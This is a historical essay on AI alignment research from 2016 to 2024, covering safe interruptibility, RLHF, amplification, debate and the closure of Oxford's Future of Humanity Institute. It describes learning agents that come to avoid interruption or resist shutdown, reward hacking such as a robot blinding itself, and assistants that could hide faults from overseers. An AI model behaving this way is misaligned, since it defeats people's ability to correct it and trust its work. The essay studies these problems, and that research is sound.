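Armstrong had earlier proposed giving an agent extra reward to make up for an interruption. In the new paper he and Orseau left the rewards alone and took over the agent's behaviour for a while instead. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. The agent's actual behaviour is then a mixture of two policies:

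θI × (interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × (agent's own policy)

The interruption policy might be to stop moving, or to step back from a cliff. I is a number from 0 to 1 that is high when the designers want an interruption, for instance because an operator has sent a signal. θ, also between 0 and 1, limits how reliably the interruption takes effect. Setting θ to 1 from the start could stop the agent from ever exploring some situations, so θ starts lower and rises towards 1 as the agent learns, which means that interruptions don't always work early in training.

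Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if these interruptions don't affect what it eventually learns. Its own policy must end up as good as it would be if nobody interrupted it again.

Orseau and Armstrong tested two standard algorithms against this definition, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table of values, Q(s, a), estimating how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. Suppose the agent takes that action, receives reward r and finds itself in a new situation, s′. It then moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target:

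Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best action in s′)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the action the agent actually takes in s′)

The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If an operator interrupts the agent in s′ and makes it do something useless, Q-learning's target stays the same, because it depends on the best action available and not on what the agent did. Sarsa's target falls, so over time Sarsa gives a lower value to actions that tend to lead to an interruption, and the agent avoids those actions.

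A small example from the paper uses a discount factor of γ = 0.5. The agent can earn a reward of 0.9 at every step in a place where nobody interrupts it, which is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8 in total. It can also earn 1 at every step in a second place, where an operator may force it to take an action that earns 0. If the operator never intervened, the second place would be worth 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2, so the agent should go there.

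If interruptions happen at least half the time, the first step still earns 1, but the second earns at most 0.5 on average, which the discount halves to 0.25. Everything after that is worth at most 0.5, so the total is at most 1.75. Sarsa learns this lower value and chooses the safe route, worth 1.8, while Q-learning still learns that the other route is worth 2.

Sarsa needs only a small change. When the operator interrupts, the algorithm calculates its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced on it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that this "Safe Sarsa" passes their test, as Q-learning does. The proofs assume that there are finitely many situations, that the agent can get from any situation to any other, and that it keeps trying every action.

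Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offered it as a counterexample to Omohundro and Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. It shows that resistance isn't inevitable in every design, but little more. The proof only covers the long run, so an agent might avoid interruptions for a very long time first. It also assumes that the designers have written a correct reward function, and in the story of the paperclip factory the reward function is wrong. They did not know whether every learning algorithm could be repaired so easily.

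MIRI (2016) welcomed Orseau and Armstrong's paper as "a new angle of attack" on corrigibility, the problem of building agents that accept correction. The paper has no experiments, and they could have written it in Oxford without a company's resources. But it studied Q-learning and Sarsa, algorithms that people actually used, whereas MIRI's earlier work was about perfect reasoners.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

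*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) went further in the same direction. Three of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and a fourth, John Schulman, worked at OpenAI. The other two, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley, had won grants from FLI in 2015.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. Its main example is a robot that cleans an office.

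| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Avoiding reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no more messes |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone, because it can't keep asking people what belongs to them |
| Safe exploration | Try out a new way of mopping and put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
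| Robustness to distributional shift | Use methods from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer gives the robot the wrong objective. Scalable oversight is about cases where somebody can judge whether the robot did well, but asking them every time is impractical. In the last two problems, the objective may be right, but the robot can still go wrong because of how it learns or because it meets situations it hasn't seen before.

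Much of this was the older worry about badly chosen goals in a less alarming form. For example, MIRI had already written about "wireheading", in which an agent tampers with its own reward, and reward hacking generalises that idea. But the new version was easier for machine learning researchers to work on, because each problem came with possible approaches and suggested experiments.

The discussion of side effects is an example. An obvious idea is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. But if the penalty depends on how much the room has changed since the robot started, the robot will try to stop everyone else from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the room with what it would have looked like if the robot had done nothing. However, "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

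Another suggestion was to penalise the robot for having influence, using a mathematical measure of how precisely its actions can control what happens next. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a button that cuts power to a million homes would barely raise this measure, because pressing it or not is a single yes-or-no choice. The penalty might also lead the robot to break a vase just so that it could no longer break it later. They offered no solution, but anyone with a simulated room and a learning algorithm could look for one.

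The sections on exploration and distributional shift could draw on a lot of existing work. Some of the authors had seen speech recognition systems give wrong answers with high confidence when the audio differed from the training data. They proposed building a speech system that could detect when its answers were uncertain, which would be useful whether or not AGI arrived.

Amodei and colleagues deliberately left superintelligence out of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). They thought extreme scenarios were unnecessary and could lead to speculative, imprecise discussions. They listed FHI and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own, with little application to modern machine learning. They bet that experiments on practical problems would also help with larger, later risks.

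They had little evidence for that bet in 2016, and it conflicts with Yudkowsky's view that builders must design a powerful system to be safe from the beginning. A fix that stops a simple robot from breaking vases might fail on a machine clever enough to get around it. Even so, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the list to introduce AI safety, alongside a newer survey that added topics such as monitoring.

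### Three hires at DeepMind

By November 2016 DeepMind had an AI safety group, and Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega had joined it as research scientists. Business Insider reported this but could not find out when the group had started. It cited *Superintelligence* and the warnings of Musk and Stephen Hawking to explain why a company would want such a group.

Of the three, Leike comes closest to having moved from an independent institute to a company. He had been at FHI and remained a research associate there after he joined DeepMind. On his website he described his work as "orthogonal to capability", and asked how one could design or learn a good objective for an agent. Krakovna had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard and had worked as an engineer at Google. She had also co-founded FLI, which mainly organised and paid for other people's research. Ortega had a doctorate in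 machine learning from Cambridge and no reported connection to MIRI or FHI, so he is an example of the field growing inside companies rather than moving there from the institutes.

Three people are too few to call a migration, and alignment research was growing at universities too. Stuart Russell, who had won FLI's largest project grant, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Amodei and colleagues cited recent work by Russell's group on agents that learn what a person wants and let that person switch them off. At the end of 2016, people looking for jobs in alignment research had more places to apply than ever before, most of them outside companies.

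### The attractions of a company in 2016

Compute was probably not the main attraction yet. Neither of the two papers needed much of it, and even people building AI at the time did not agree that compute was their biggest shortage. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that "massive clusters help" but mattered less than the ideas of top researchers.

Companies paid much better. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million a year each. OpenAI's founding researchers earned $275,000 each, so four of them together earned more than either institute's whole annual budget. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make all of them "massive counteroffers", and he raised their pay by $100,000 to keep them. Ian Goodfellow, a well-known deep learning researcher, was earning $765,000 a year in cash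 and stock at Google, according to Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder. That was more than twice FLI's largest project grant, which was meant to last up to three years.

These salaries were for machine learning researchers in general, and there are no comparable figures for Leike, Krakovna or Ortega. Pay also wasn't the only factor in where researchers chose to work. Wojciech Zaremba helped found OpenAI despite a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, and Altman told Musk that the founding team cared about the mission.

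Joining a company also gave people worried about advanced AI a chance to influence those likely to build it. Legg had made this argument in 2008, and Altman made a similar one when he said that somebody other than Google should build it first. The argument was more convincing by 2016, because DeepMind's program had beaten professional Go players and the companies were visibly ahead. Leike wanted to work on objectives for reinforcement learning agents, and DeepMind had many people who built such agents. A researcher at FHI could write a paper with one of them, as Armstrong did, but couldn't talk with the whole group from day to day.

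None of this proves why any particular person moved. Krakovna said publicly that she was excited to join an "amazing team", but most people say similar things about a new job, so her statement is weak evidence of her reasons.

Equipment was already starting to matter more relative to ideas. In September 2016, seven months after Sutskever had played down large clusters, Altman sent Musk the terms of a proposed deal with Microsoft, under which OpenAI would pay $10 million for $60 million worth of compute.

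## 2017 to 2019: learning from human feedback and the case for working inside companies

In November 2016, while DeepMind was still forming its safety group, Paul Christiano published an argument about the kind of AI that alignment researchers should prepare for. He had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with five others, and by March 2017 he was working at OpenAI. He had also written several papers on agent foundations, according to *What just happened?*, a critical essay by a former member of DeepMind's safety team who later worked at OpenAI.

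### Prosaic AI alignment

Christiano used "prosaic AGI" to mean a machine that can do what people do, but whose makers learned nothing fundamentally new about how intelligence works. They would have run existing methods, such as neural networks and reinforcement learning, with far more compute. He put the chance that AGI would arrive this way at more than 10%. Prosaic AI alignment is the problem of getting such a machine to do what people want.

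He worried that reinforcement learning works best with a reward that a computer can easily calculate, such as money. He imagined an automated company trained to maximise its profit. While the company is weak, its shareholders and the law can keep it in check. A much more capable version might outcompete human firms, influence governments and extort people, and nobody knew how to train it to look after its shareholders' broader interests. People could agree to keep such systems weak, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

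Christiano disagreed with people who thought it was too early to work on alignment because nobody knew what powerful AI would look like. He argued that researchers could already write code that might become a superhuman reinforcement learner with enough compute, but no idea for aligning it was developed enough to code. He also argued that knowing the details of the eventual design would help less than people expected. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on the design, and a researcher bets on the likeliest one, which has probability p of being correct. Knowing the design in advance would then make the work at most 1/p times as efficient, or four times if p is 25%.

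He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times more important if AGI arrived within 15 years than if it came later, and AGI that came soon was more likely to be prosaic.

MIRI's researchers doubted that anyone could align a prosaic AGI. In MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), Nate Soares, who ran the institute, wrote that a system built on principles like today's would be too opaque to align in practice. He compared machine learning with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, but the brains it produced pursue things that were only correlated with spreading genes in the past, which is why people eat ice cream and use birth control. Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, repeatedly making small adjustments to the parameters in whatever direction improves the score. Soares feared that this could likewise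 produce a very capable system whose goals differed from those its developers had trained it on. MIRI therefore began looking for an alternative to gradient descent that people could understand from the start, and kept the technical details private.

Christiano thought the comparison with evolution showed that the problem exists, but not how hard it is, because no one was guiding evolution to avoid it. He thought developers could train a system in situations where the intended goal and other goals lead to different behaviour, try to understand its reasoning, and use a slightly less capable AI to help supervise it. He compared the task to breeding an animal for docility, which he expected to be much easier than breeding one to care about a precise goal.

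Christiano did not claim to know that prosaic alignment would work. In a 2019 interview with Asya Bergal, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, he said there wasn't good evidence for confident pessimism. If the problem was impossible, he wanted strong evidence of that, because it might persuade AI developers to choose another approach or coordinate with one another. But only simple versions of the techniques in his reply to MIRI existed, and he was counting on much more sophisticated ones. No AI system was capable enough for either side to test its prediction.

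Anyone who accepted Christiano's argument had a good reason to consider working at a company. If AGI was going to be a larger version of existing systems, researchers could learn about aligning it by experimenting on those systems. DeepMind and OpenAI had some of the best ones, along with the people who knew how to train them.

The argument didn't require anyone to join a company, though. Christiano himself thought that the alignment ideas of the time depended only weakly on engineering details, so a researcher could make progress on them almost anywhere. He later explained in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session with readers, that he had left OpenAI largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and that he didn't think OpenAI was the best place for it.

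Working at OpenAI also had a downside. *What just happened?* argues that Christiano's reputation made OpenAI's whole strategy look better to people who cared about alignment, even though his colleagues often had quite different reasons for working on the same projects. It reports finding no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there. Most employees don't criticise their employers in public, but their silence is a problem if outsiders rely on them to judge whether the company is acting safely.

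### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $30 million in equal payments over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee its safety and governance work. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy offered general support. OpenAI could also spend that money on capabilities research, which was most of its work at the time.

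Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it was making the grant more for this partnership than for anything the money would buy. It wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, employed top researchers and was advancing the state of the art. It thought such organisations would be essential for creating places where people could do technical safety research effectively, especially if industry became more important relative to academia. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done".

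The independent institutes received much less. Open Philanthropy granted FHI $1,995,425 in the same month (*Future of Humanity Institute*, 2017) and MIRI $3.75 million over three years that October (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). OpenAI's grant, also over three years, was eight times the size of MIRI's.

Open Philanthropy defended the difference by arguing that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Shane Legg had put a similar view to Yudkowsky in 2008, but now a major funder of the institutes held it.

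The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* attacked the grant soon afterwards. Its author had once shared a house with Christiano and considered him one of the most careful thinkers on AI safety, but thought OpenAI should not exist. The essay argued that if OpenAI's research was leading towards superintelligence, OpenAI had given DeepMind a close competitor, leaving DeepMind no time to stop and check its work. OpenAI's habit of publishing results would also help other competitors who might care less about safety.

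The author thought it more likely that OpenAI's research had little to do with superintelligence. In that case, the harm would be that OpenAI drew money, attention and talented people away from places like MIRI and FHI that worked on the problem directly. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI, FHI, FLI and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley combined. It would also take up much of Karnofsky's time for AI safety.

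The objection about a race depends partly on whether DeepMind would have used a long lead to slow down, and nobody could show that it would. But the grant was large enough to matter to OpenAI's progress. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so it spent roughly $32 million in total. The grant paid $10 million a year, almost a third of that. In its published explanation, Open Philanthropy did not discuss whether the money might bring dangerous AI closer.

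Open Philanthropy also disclosed some close personal ties. Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had moved from Google to OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its criteria. Some of that advice may have come from OpenAI's own staff, but that doesn't make the judgement wrong, and many outsiders would have picked the same two organisations.

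### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

According to GiveWell's (2017) transcript, Karnofsky told a group of donors in San Francisco in June 2017 that it was easy to ask an AI to maximise the money in a bank account, but that people had only the fuzziest idea of what it meant to "make the world a nice place". As an example of research on goals that are hard to define, he mentioned a new paper in which people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

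*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported training agents on people's preferences. Researchers had trained agents on people's ratings and rankings before, but mostly on much simpler tasks. Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI, while Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg were at DeepMind. Tom Brown was also an author.

A backflip is hard to describe in a formula and hard for a person to demonstrate, especially for a robot with one leg and no arms, but most people can watch two attempts and say which looks more like a backflip. Christiano and colleagues used such comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that estimates how much reward a person would want each action to receive. The agent then learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, using these estimates as its rewards.

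The agent moved around in a simulation and tried to increase its predicted reward. Meanwhile, the program showed a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person could prefer either clip, call them equally good or say that they weren't comparable. The program used the answers to update the reward model, which changed the agent's rewards and therefore its behaviour, producing new clips to compare.

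To learn from a comparison, the reward model has to turn its rewards into a prediction about what the person will choose. It adds up the predicted rewards over each clip. If the totals are R(A) for clip A and R(B) for clip B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

Suppose clip A has three steps with predicted rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and clip B has three steps with 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The totals are 1.5 and 0.5. Since e^1.5 is about 4.48 and e^0.5 is about 1.65, the probability that the person prefers A is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or about 73%.

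Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person prefers A and 1.31 if the person prefers B. A surprising answer therefore changes the model more. If the person prefers B, training raises the model's estimates for what happened in B and lowers them for what happened in A.

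People also make mistakes, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person was answering at random, which lowers the 73% to about 71%. They trained several reward models and mostly asked people to compare pairs for which the models' predictions differed. This was a rough way to find useful questions, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

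The experiments covered standard tasks, where a real reward function existed but the agent had no access to it, and new behaviours for which nobody had written a reward function.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 for each | Usually close to an agent trained on the real reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 for each | Mixed |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
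| A two-legged robot moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned the behaviour |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Level for much of the time, but confused by changes of background |

People took an average of three to five seconds per comparison, so each standard task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The backflip needed less than an hour. The agents received feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the simulation.

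The Atari results show the method's limits more clearly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the agent improved a lot but didn't match one trained on the real score, even when a computer program gave perfectly consistent answers in place of a person. In Q*bert, an agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. In the driving game Enduro, an agent trained by people did better than one trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

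Each robot result with human feedback came from a single run, so small differences from the other methods may be due to chance. On two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback instead of a contractor.

The most important failure came from a variation in which a program replaced the person and gave all its feedback at the beginning. In Pong, some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and hit the ball back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike explained why this happens. As the agent learns, it reaches situations that were not in the reward model's training data. The model doesn't detect that these situations are unfamiliar and still makes confident predictions, so the agent learns to pursue rewards that no person would have given.

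Continued feedback fixed the problem in Pong, where anyone can see that the agent isn't scoring, but it would not fix bad behaviour that looked good to people. Leike called the method a "small step" and listed other problems it left open, such as safe exploration and side effects. In a 2018 follow-up, the agent started by imitating human demonstrations. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains that the follow-up also used those demonstrations as extra comparisons, assuming that a person's attempt is always better than the agent's.

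Researchers now call the general approach reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the companies later used it to train language models. It was cheap in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari experiment used about $25 of compute on a rented machine with a single graphics chip, and that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. A thousand runs would have cost $25,000 in compute, which MIRI or FHI could have paid. But the companies had a group of people who could get deep reinforcement learning to work, which the institutes mostly lacked.

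### Supervising work that people can't judge

Comparing clips works only when people can tell which behaviour is better. Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and justifies it with a physics argument nobody can follow. If people approve such designs, they are no longer supervising the AI, but if they always refuse, they give up much of what a very capable AI could do.

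Scalable oversight began as the problem of having to ask people for feedback too often, but by 2018 it increasingly meant helping people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. Company researchers had three main proposals, all of which used AI to assist the human supervisor. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) lists all three among the major contenders for aligning systems based on current machine learning.

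Christiano's proposal was iterated amplification. It starts with a person and a simple AI assistant, A0. The person answers hard questions by breaking them into easier ones and giving these to many copies of A0, so the person and the copies together can do more than either could alone. Developers then train a new assistant, A1, to imitate the answers of the whole group, but faster. The person next works with copies of A1, and the developers train A2 to imitate that larger group. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical post, summarises the cycle as

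A(n+1) = Distil(Amplify(H, A(n))),

where H is the person, "amplify" means working with many copies of the assistant, and "distil" means training a single system to imitate the result. The hope is that each assistant will be more capable than the last and still do what the person wants.

Yudkowsky objected that well-meaning parts can add up to something that isn't well-meaning. If each person in a huge bureaucracy handles one tiny piece of a problem, nobody may understand what the whole is doing, and in that case their good intentions can't guide it. He asked how a series of people who each worked for one day, long enough to learn algebra, would invent an advanced technique that none of them could understand. He also thought that an AI able to imitate people accurately would already be dangerously capable.

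Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. His plan depended on making the group more capable without allowing a harmful search for solutions at any stage, and he accepted that some of the problems Yudkowsky raised were hard. He thought they mostly disagreed about how far people can break thinking down into small pieces, and he wanted to settle this with experiments on simple tasks. These experiments needed capable AI assistants, so this philosophical dispute gave him a reason to work with current machine learning.

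Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems give competing answers to a question and take turns criticising each other's case, and training rewards the one that a human judge decides was more truthful and useful. One system might recommend a holiday in Bali, and the other might point out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The judge only has to understand the passport problem when the opponent raises it, not think of it unprompted. In a small test with pictures of handwritten digits, the judge was a program that saw six pixels of each picture. It identified 59.4% of the digits from random pixels and 88.9% when two debating agents chose the pixels. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose, which may not hold if a clever speaker can easily sway the judge.

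Leike and his colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling later that year. It uses the same kind of reward model as the backflip experiment, but AI assistants help the person give feedback. Suppose someone wants to train an AI to write a fantasy novel. Reading thousands of drafts would take too long, so the person first trains simpler assistants to summarise plots, check grammar and follow how the characters develop. People can supervise these assistants directly or with the help of still simpler ones. The person then uses the assistants' reports to compare drafts of the novel, and these comparisons train the novelist's reward model. The idea assumes that judging work is easier than producing it. If an assistant learns to leave out a novel's faults, the person will end up rewarding bad novels.

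These proposals have a lot in common, and *What just happened?* describes them as possibly equivalent. None of them fully answers MIRI's comparison with evolution. They mainly aim to reward the right behaviour, whereas Soares was concerned that a system might receive exactly the right rewards in training and still end up with other goals. Hubinger, himself a research fellow at MIRI, called getting the training objective right "outer alignment" and getting the system to adopt it "inner alignment". He thought earlier work had concentrated on outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment.

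### Inside DeepMind's safety team

DeepMind's safety researchers were marginal within the company. By 2018 Legg had founded the technical AGI safety team and the AGI team, which some employees nicknamed the "danger team". According to *What just happened?*, whose writer joined in 2018, both groups took AGI unusually seriously for DeepMind, which made it hard for them to recruit. The safety team mainly hired people without conventional machine learning backgrounds. The AGI team consisted mostly of engineers, because few research scientists wanted to work on AGI.

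Leike's account from the time supports this. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, he said that the safety team most lacked people with machine learning PhDs. He encouraged listeners to get a PhD or equivalent experience and then apply.

DeepMind employed many machine learning researchers, so the shortage wasn't simply a matter of pay or equipment. Someone with the right PhD could usually join another team and work on something their colleagues respected more. In GiveWell's transcript, Karnofsky describes the same problem across the field, where senior researchers already had their own interests and junior ones saw no career in a subject that senior people ignored.

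The people the safety team hired might otherwise have gone to MIRI or FHI, but there is no public list of its early members' other job offers.

Leike also told Wiblin and Harris that "AI safety" was an unfortunate name, because it suggested that other AI research was unsafe, which he said was not true. Yudkowsky would have disagreed strongly. Leike may have meant only that the AI systems of 2018 weren't dangerous, but as a safety researcher at an AI company, he also had an obvious reason to avoid offending his colleagues.

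Inside DeepMind he made bolder predictions, arguing in a 2019 talk to the safety team that AGI might be about six years away, partly because existing methods would keep improving with more compute. *What just happened?* recalls almost nobody at DeepMind except Legg being sympathetic. Many of the company's leading scientists expected progress to come from new algorithms, and the few who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed it would need a body, at least a simulated one. The safety team's research reflected these views. That year Leike, Martic and a colleague used imitation and human feedback to train characters in a virtual world to follow written instructions.

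Even Legg, a co-founder, seemed somewhat sidelined by then, and Demis Hassabis held nearly all the executive power. These are the memories of one person, who wrote them down years later and had come to regret much of what the field did. Still, they suggest that safety researchers inside a leading company got access to its methods sooner than any influence over its plans.

### OpenAI becomes a capped-profit company

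OpenAI had started as a nonprofit partly so that nobody would have a financial reason to rush. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they could not raise enough money that way. In March they announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit's board would control. Investors and employees could profit from it up to a limit, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times what they had put in.

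OpenAI said it would need to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and talented staff. Two years earlier, its whole budget had been about $32 million. The limit on investors' returns, 100 times their investment, was so high that most would never reach it, so it did little to reduce their interest in OpenAI's commercial success. The main protection for the original mission was the board, on which Karnofsky held one seat.

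Some of OpenAI's alignment researchers wanted the extra compute for their own work. *What just happened?* quotes Amodei telling the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model, a program that learns to predict text, strong enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about human values. That required more computing power than one rented graphics chip could provide. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, more than 30 times as much as Open Philanthropy had given.

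## How MIRI and FHI lost their central place, 2018 to 2024

In October 2019, three months after Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, FHI had about 40 employees, along with interns, summer fellows and visiting academics, and its staff were struggling to fit in more desks. FHI had kept growing during the roughly three years that DeepMind had had a safety group.

FHI's main funder was now Open Philanthropy, which granted it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about three times what James Martin's school at Oxford, the reinsurer Amlin and private donors had together given FHI between 2005 and 2016. According to Sandberg, it was the largest donation that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, had ever received.

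### FHI at its largest

Much of FHI's growth was outside alignment research. It had set up a team on biological risks, and in 2018 it started a programme that gave young researchers two years to work on almost any subject FHI studied. The Governance of AI Program, which Allan Dafoe had joined FHI to establish in 2017, became its largest team. It studied how governments and companies might manage advanced AI, because a technical solution to alignment would achieve little if developers didn't use it.

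FHI still did alignment research, some of it quite close to what the companies were doing. Owain Evans and two of the young researchers helped create a test of how truthful AI systems are, and Ough reports that major developers still use it. Jan Leike returned to FHI for a discussion of AI safety in January 2018, more than a year after he moved to DeepMind.

In a 2019 report, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that many tasks don't need an agent with goals of its own. He thought people could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from a large collection of AI services, each doing a particular job, and avoid some of the dangers of agents. This directly challenged the field's usual picture of advanced AI and the idealised agents on which FHI and MIRI had built much of their early theory. Drexler finished the report shortly before large language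 models became prominent, and Sandberg thinks it anticipated many later developments.

### The freeze at Oxford

FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million. The Faculty of Philosophy had too little administrative capacity to hire people quickly, and in 2020 it stopped FHI from hiring or raising money, apart from occasional negotiated exceptions.

A hiring freeze was especially damaging to FHI because most of its researchers had contracts of two or three years. FHI used short contracts because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and Sandberg guesses that it offered an extension to about 30% of these researchers. An institute that had 40 people on three-year contracts, renewed 30% of the contracts and couldn't hire would have 12 people left after three years, even if no other employer approached any of them.

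FHI shrank quickly. Its governance team left in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. By June 2022, FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. Sandberg blames the freeze for the loss of lead researchers and especially junior ones.

FHI's staff had many complaints about Oxford's administration. They invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant paid into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. A more serious problem arose in 2020, when Jan Kulveit was running a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19. A donor offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world, and Kulveit would have used some of it to hire outside software engineers. The university's procedures made the grant too difficult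 to accept, so the project didn't expand.

Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the faculty had imposed the freezes to stifle FHI. Some people who had worked there also thought FHI had caused much of the trouble itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Many of the offences were petty. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments, and once FHI forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card and the faculty had to pay the bill.

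The faculty valued papers in prestigious philosophy journals, while FHI wanted ideas that might improve the world and didn't much mind where they were published. FHI had grown larger than the faculty that was supposed to supervise it, and most of its staff weren't philosophers. When FHI got Open Philanthropy to ask Oxford's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, the request was badly received.

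Sandberg's own list of FHI's failures supports some of the criticism. He writes that the institute put too little effort into university politics and made several serious mistakes in dealing with other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how people would take its messages. It also kept its informal structure too long as it grew.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, made a similar complaint when he resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Nick Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom told Ough that this had set FHI back by about a year.

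The Global Priorities Institute, another young organisation interested in very large questions, survived in the same faculty while FHI was closing. Ough describes it as less zany and easier for other academics to understand. Its survival is some evidence that the faculty could work with an unconventional institute, although the faculty had much less to object to in this case.

FHI's position worsened in January 2023, when Bostrom published and apologised for an email he had written in 1996. In it he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and quoted a racial slur. Oxford suspended him during an investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues. The university then would not discuss the institute's future with FHI's staff, because that was a matter for the director. In August the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and thought his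 apology was sincere.

To save FHI, senior staff considered hiring a chief executive to run it while Bostrom directed the research, moving the institute to the physics faculty or one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the university altogether. None of this happened, partly because they valued the connection with Oxford. In late 2023 the philosophy faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

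Oxford has said little about its reasons. In a short statement, it said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It also recognised FHI's important contribution to an emerging field. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with the decision, and Oxford hasn't contradicted him.

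Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from FHI's side, and it can't show whether the faculty wanted to destroy the institute or was tired of administering it. Bostrom now wishes he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

### Where FHI's researchers went

Ough says former FHI staff work at leading AI companies, think tanks and government agencies, but he describes the later careers of only a few, most of them senior. Neither he nor Sandberg counts how many of FHI's staff went to companies.

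| Researcher | Main subjects at FHI | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Alignment | DeepMind, then OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Stuart Armstrong | Alignment | Co-founder of a startup trying to develop safe AI |
| Eric Drexler | Nanotechnology and AI | AI governance and strategy |
| Toby Ord | Existential risk and ethics | AI governance at the Oxford Martin School |
| Anders Sandberg | Emerging technology and the long-term future | The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research |

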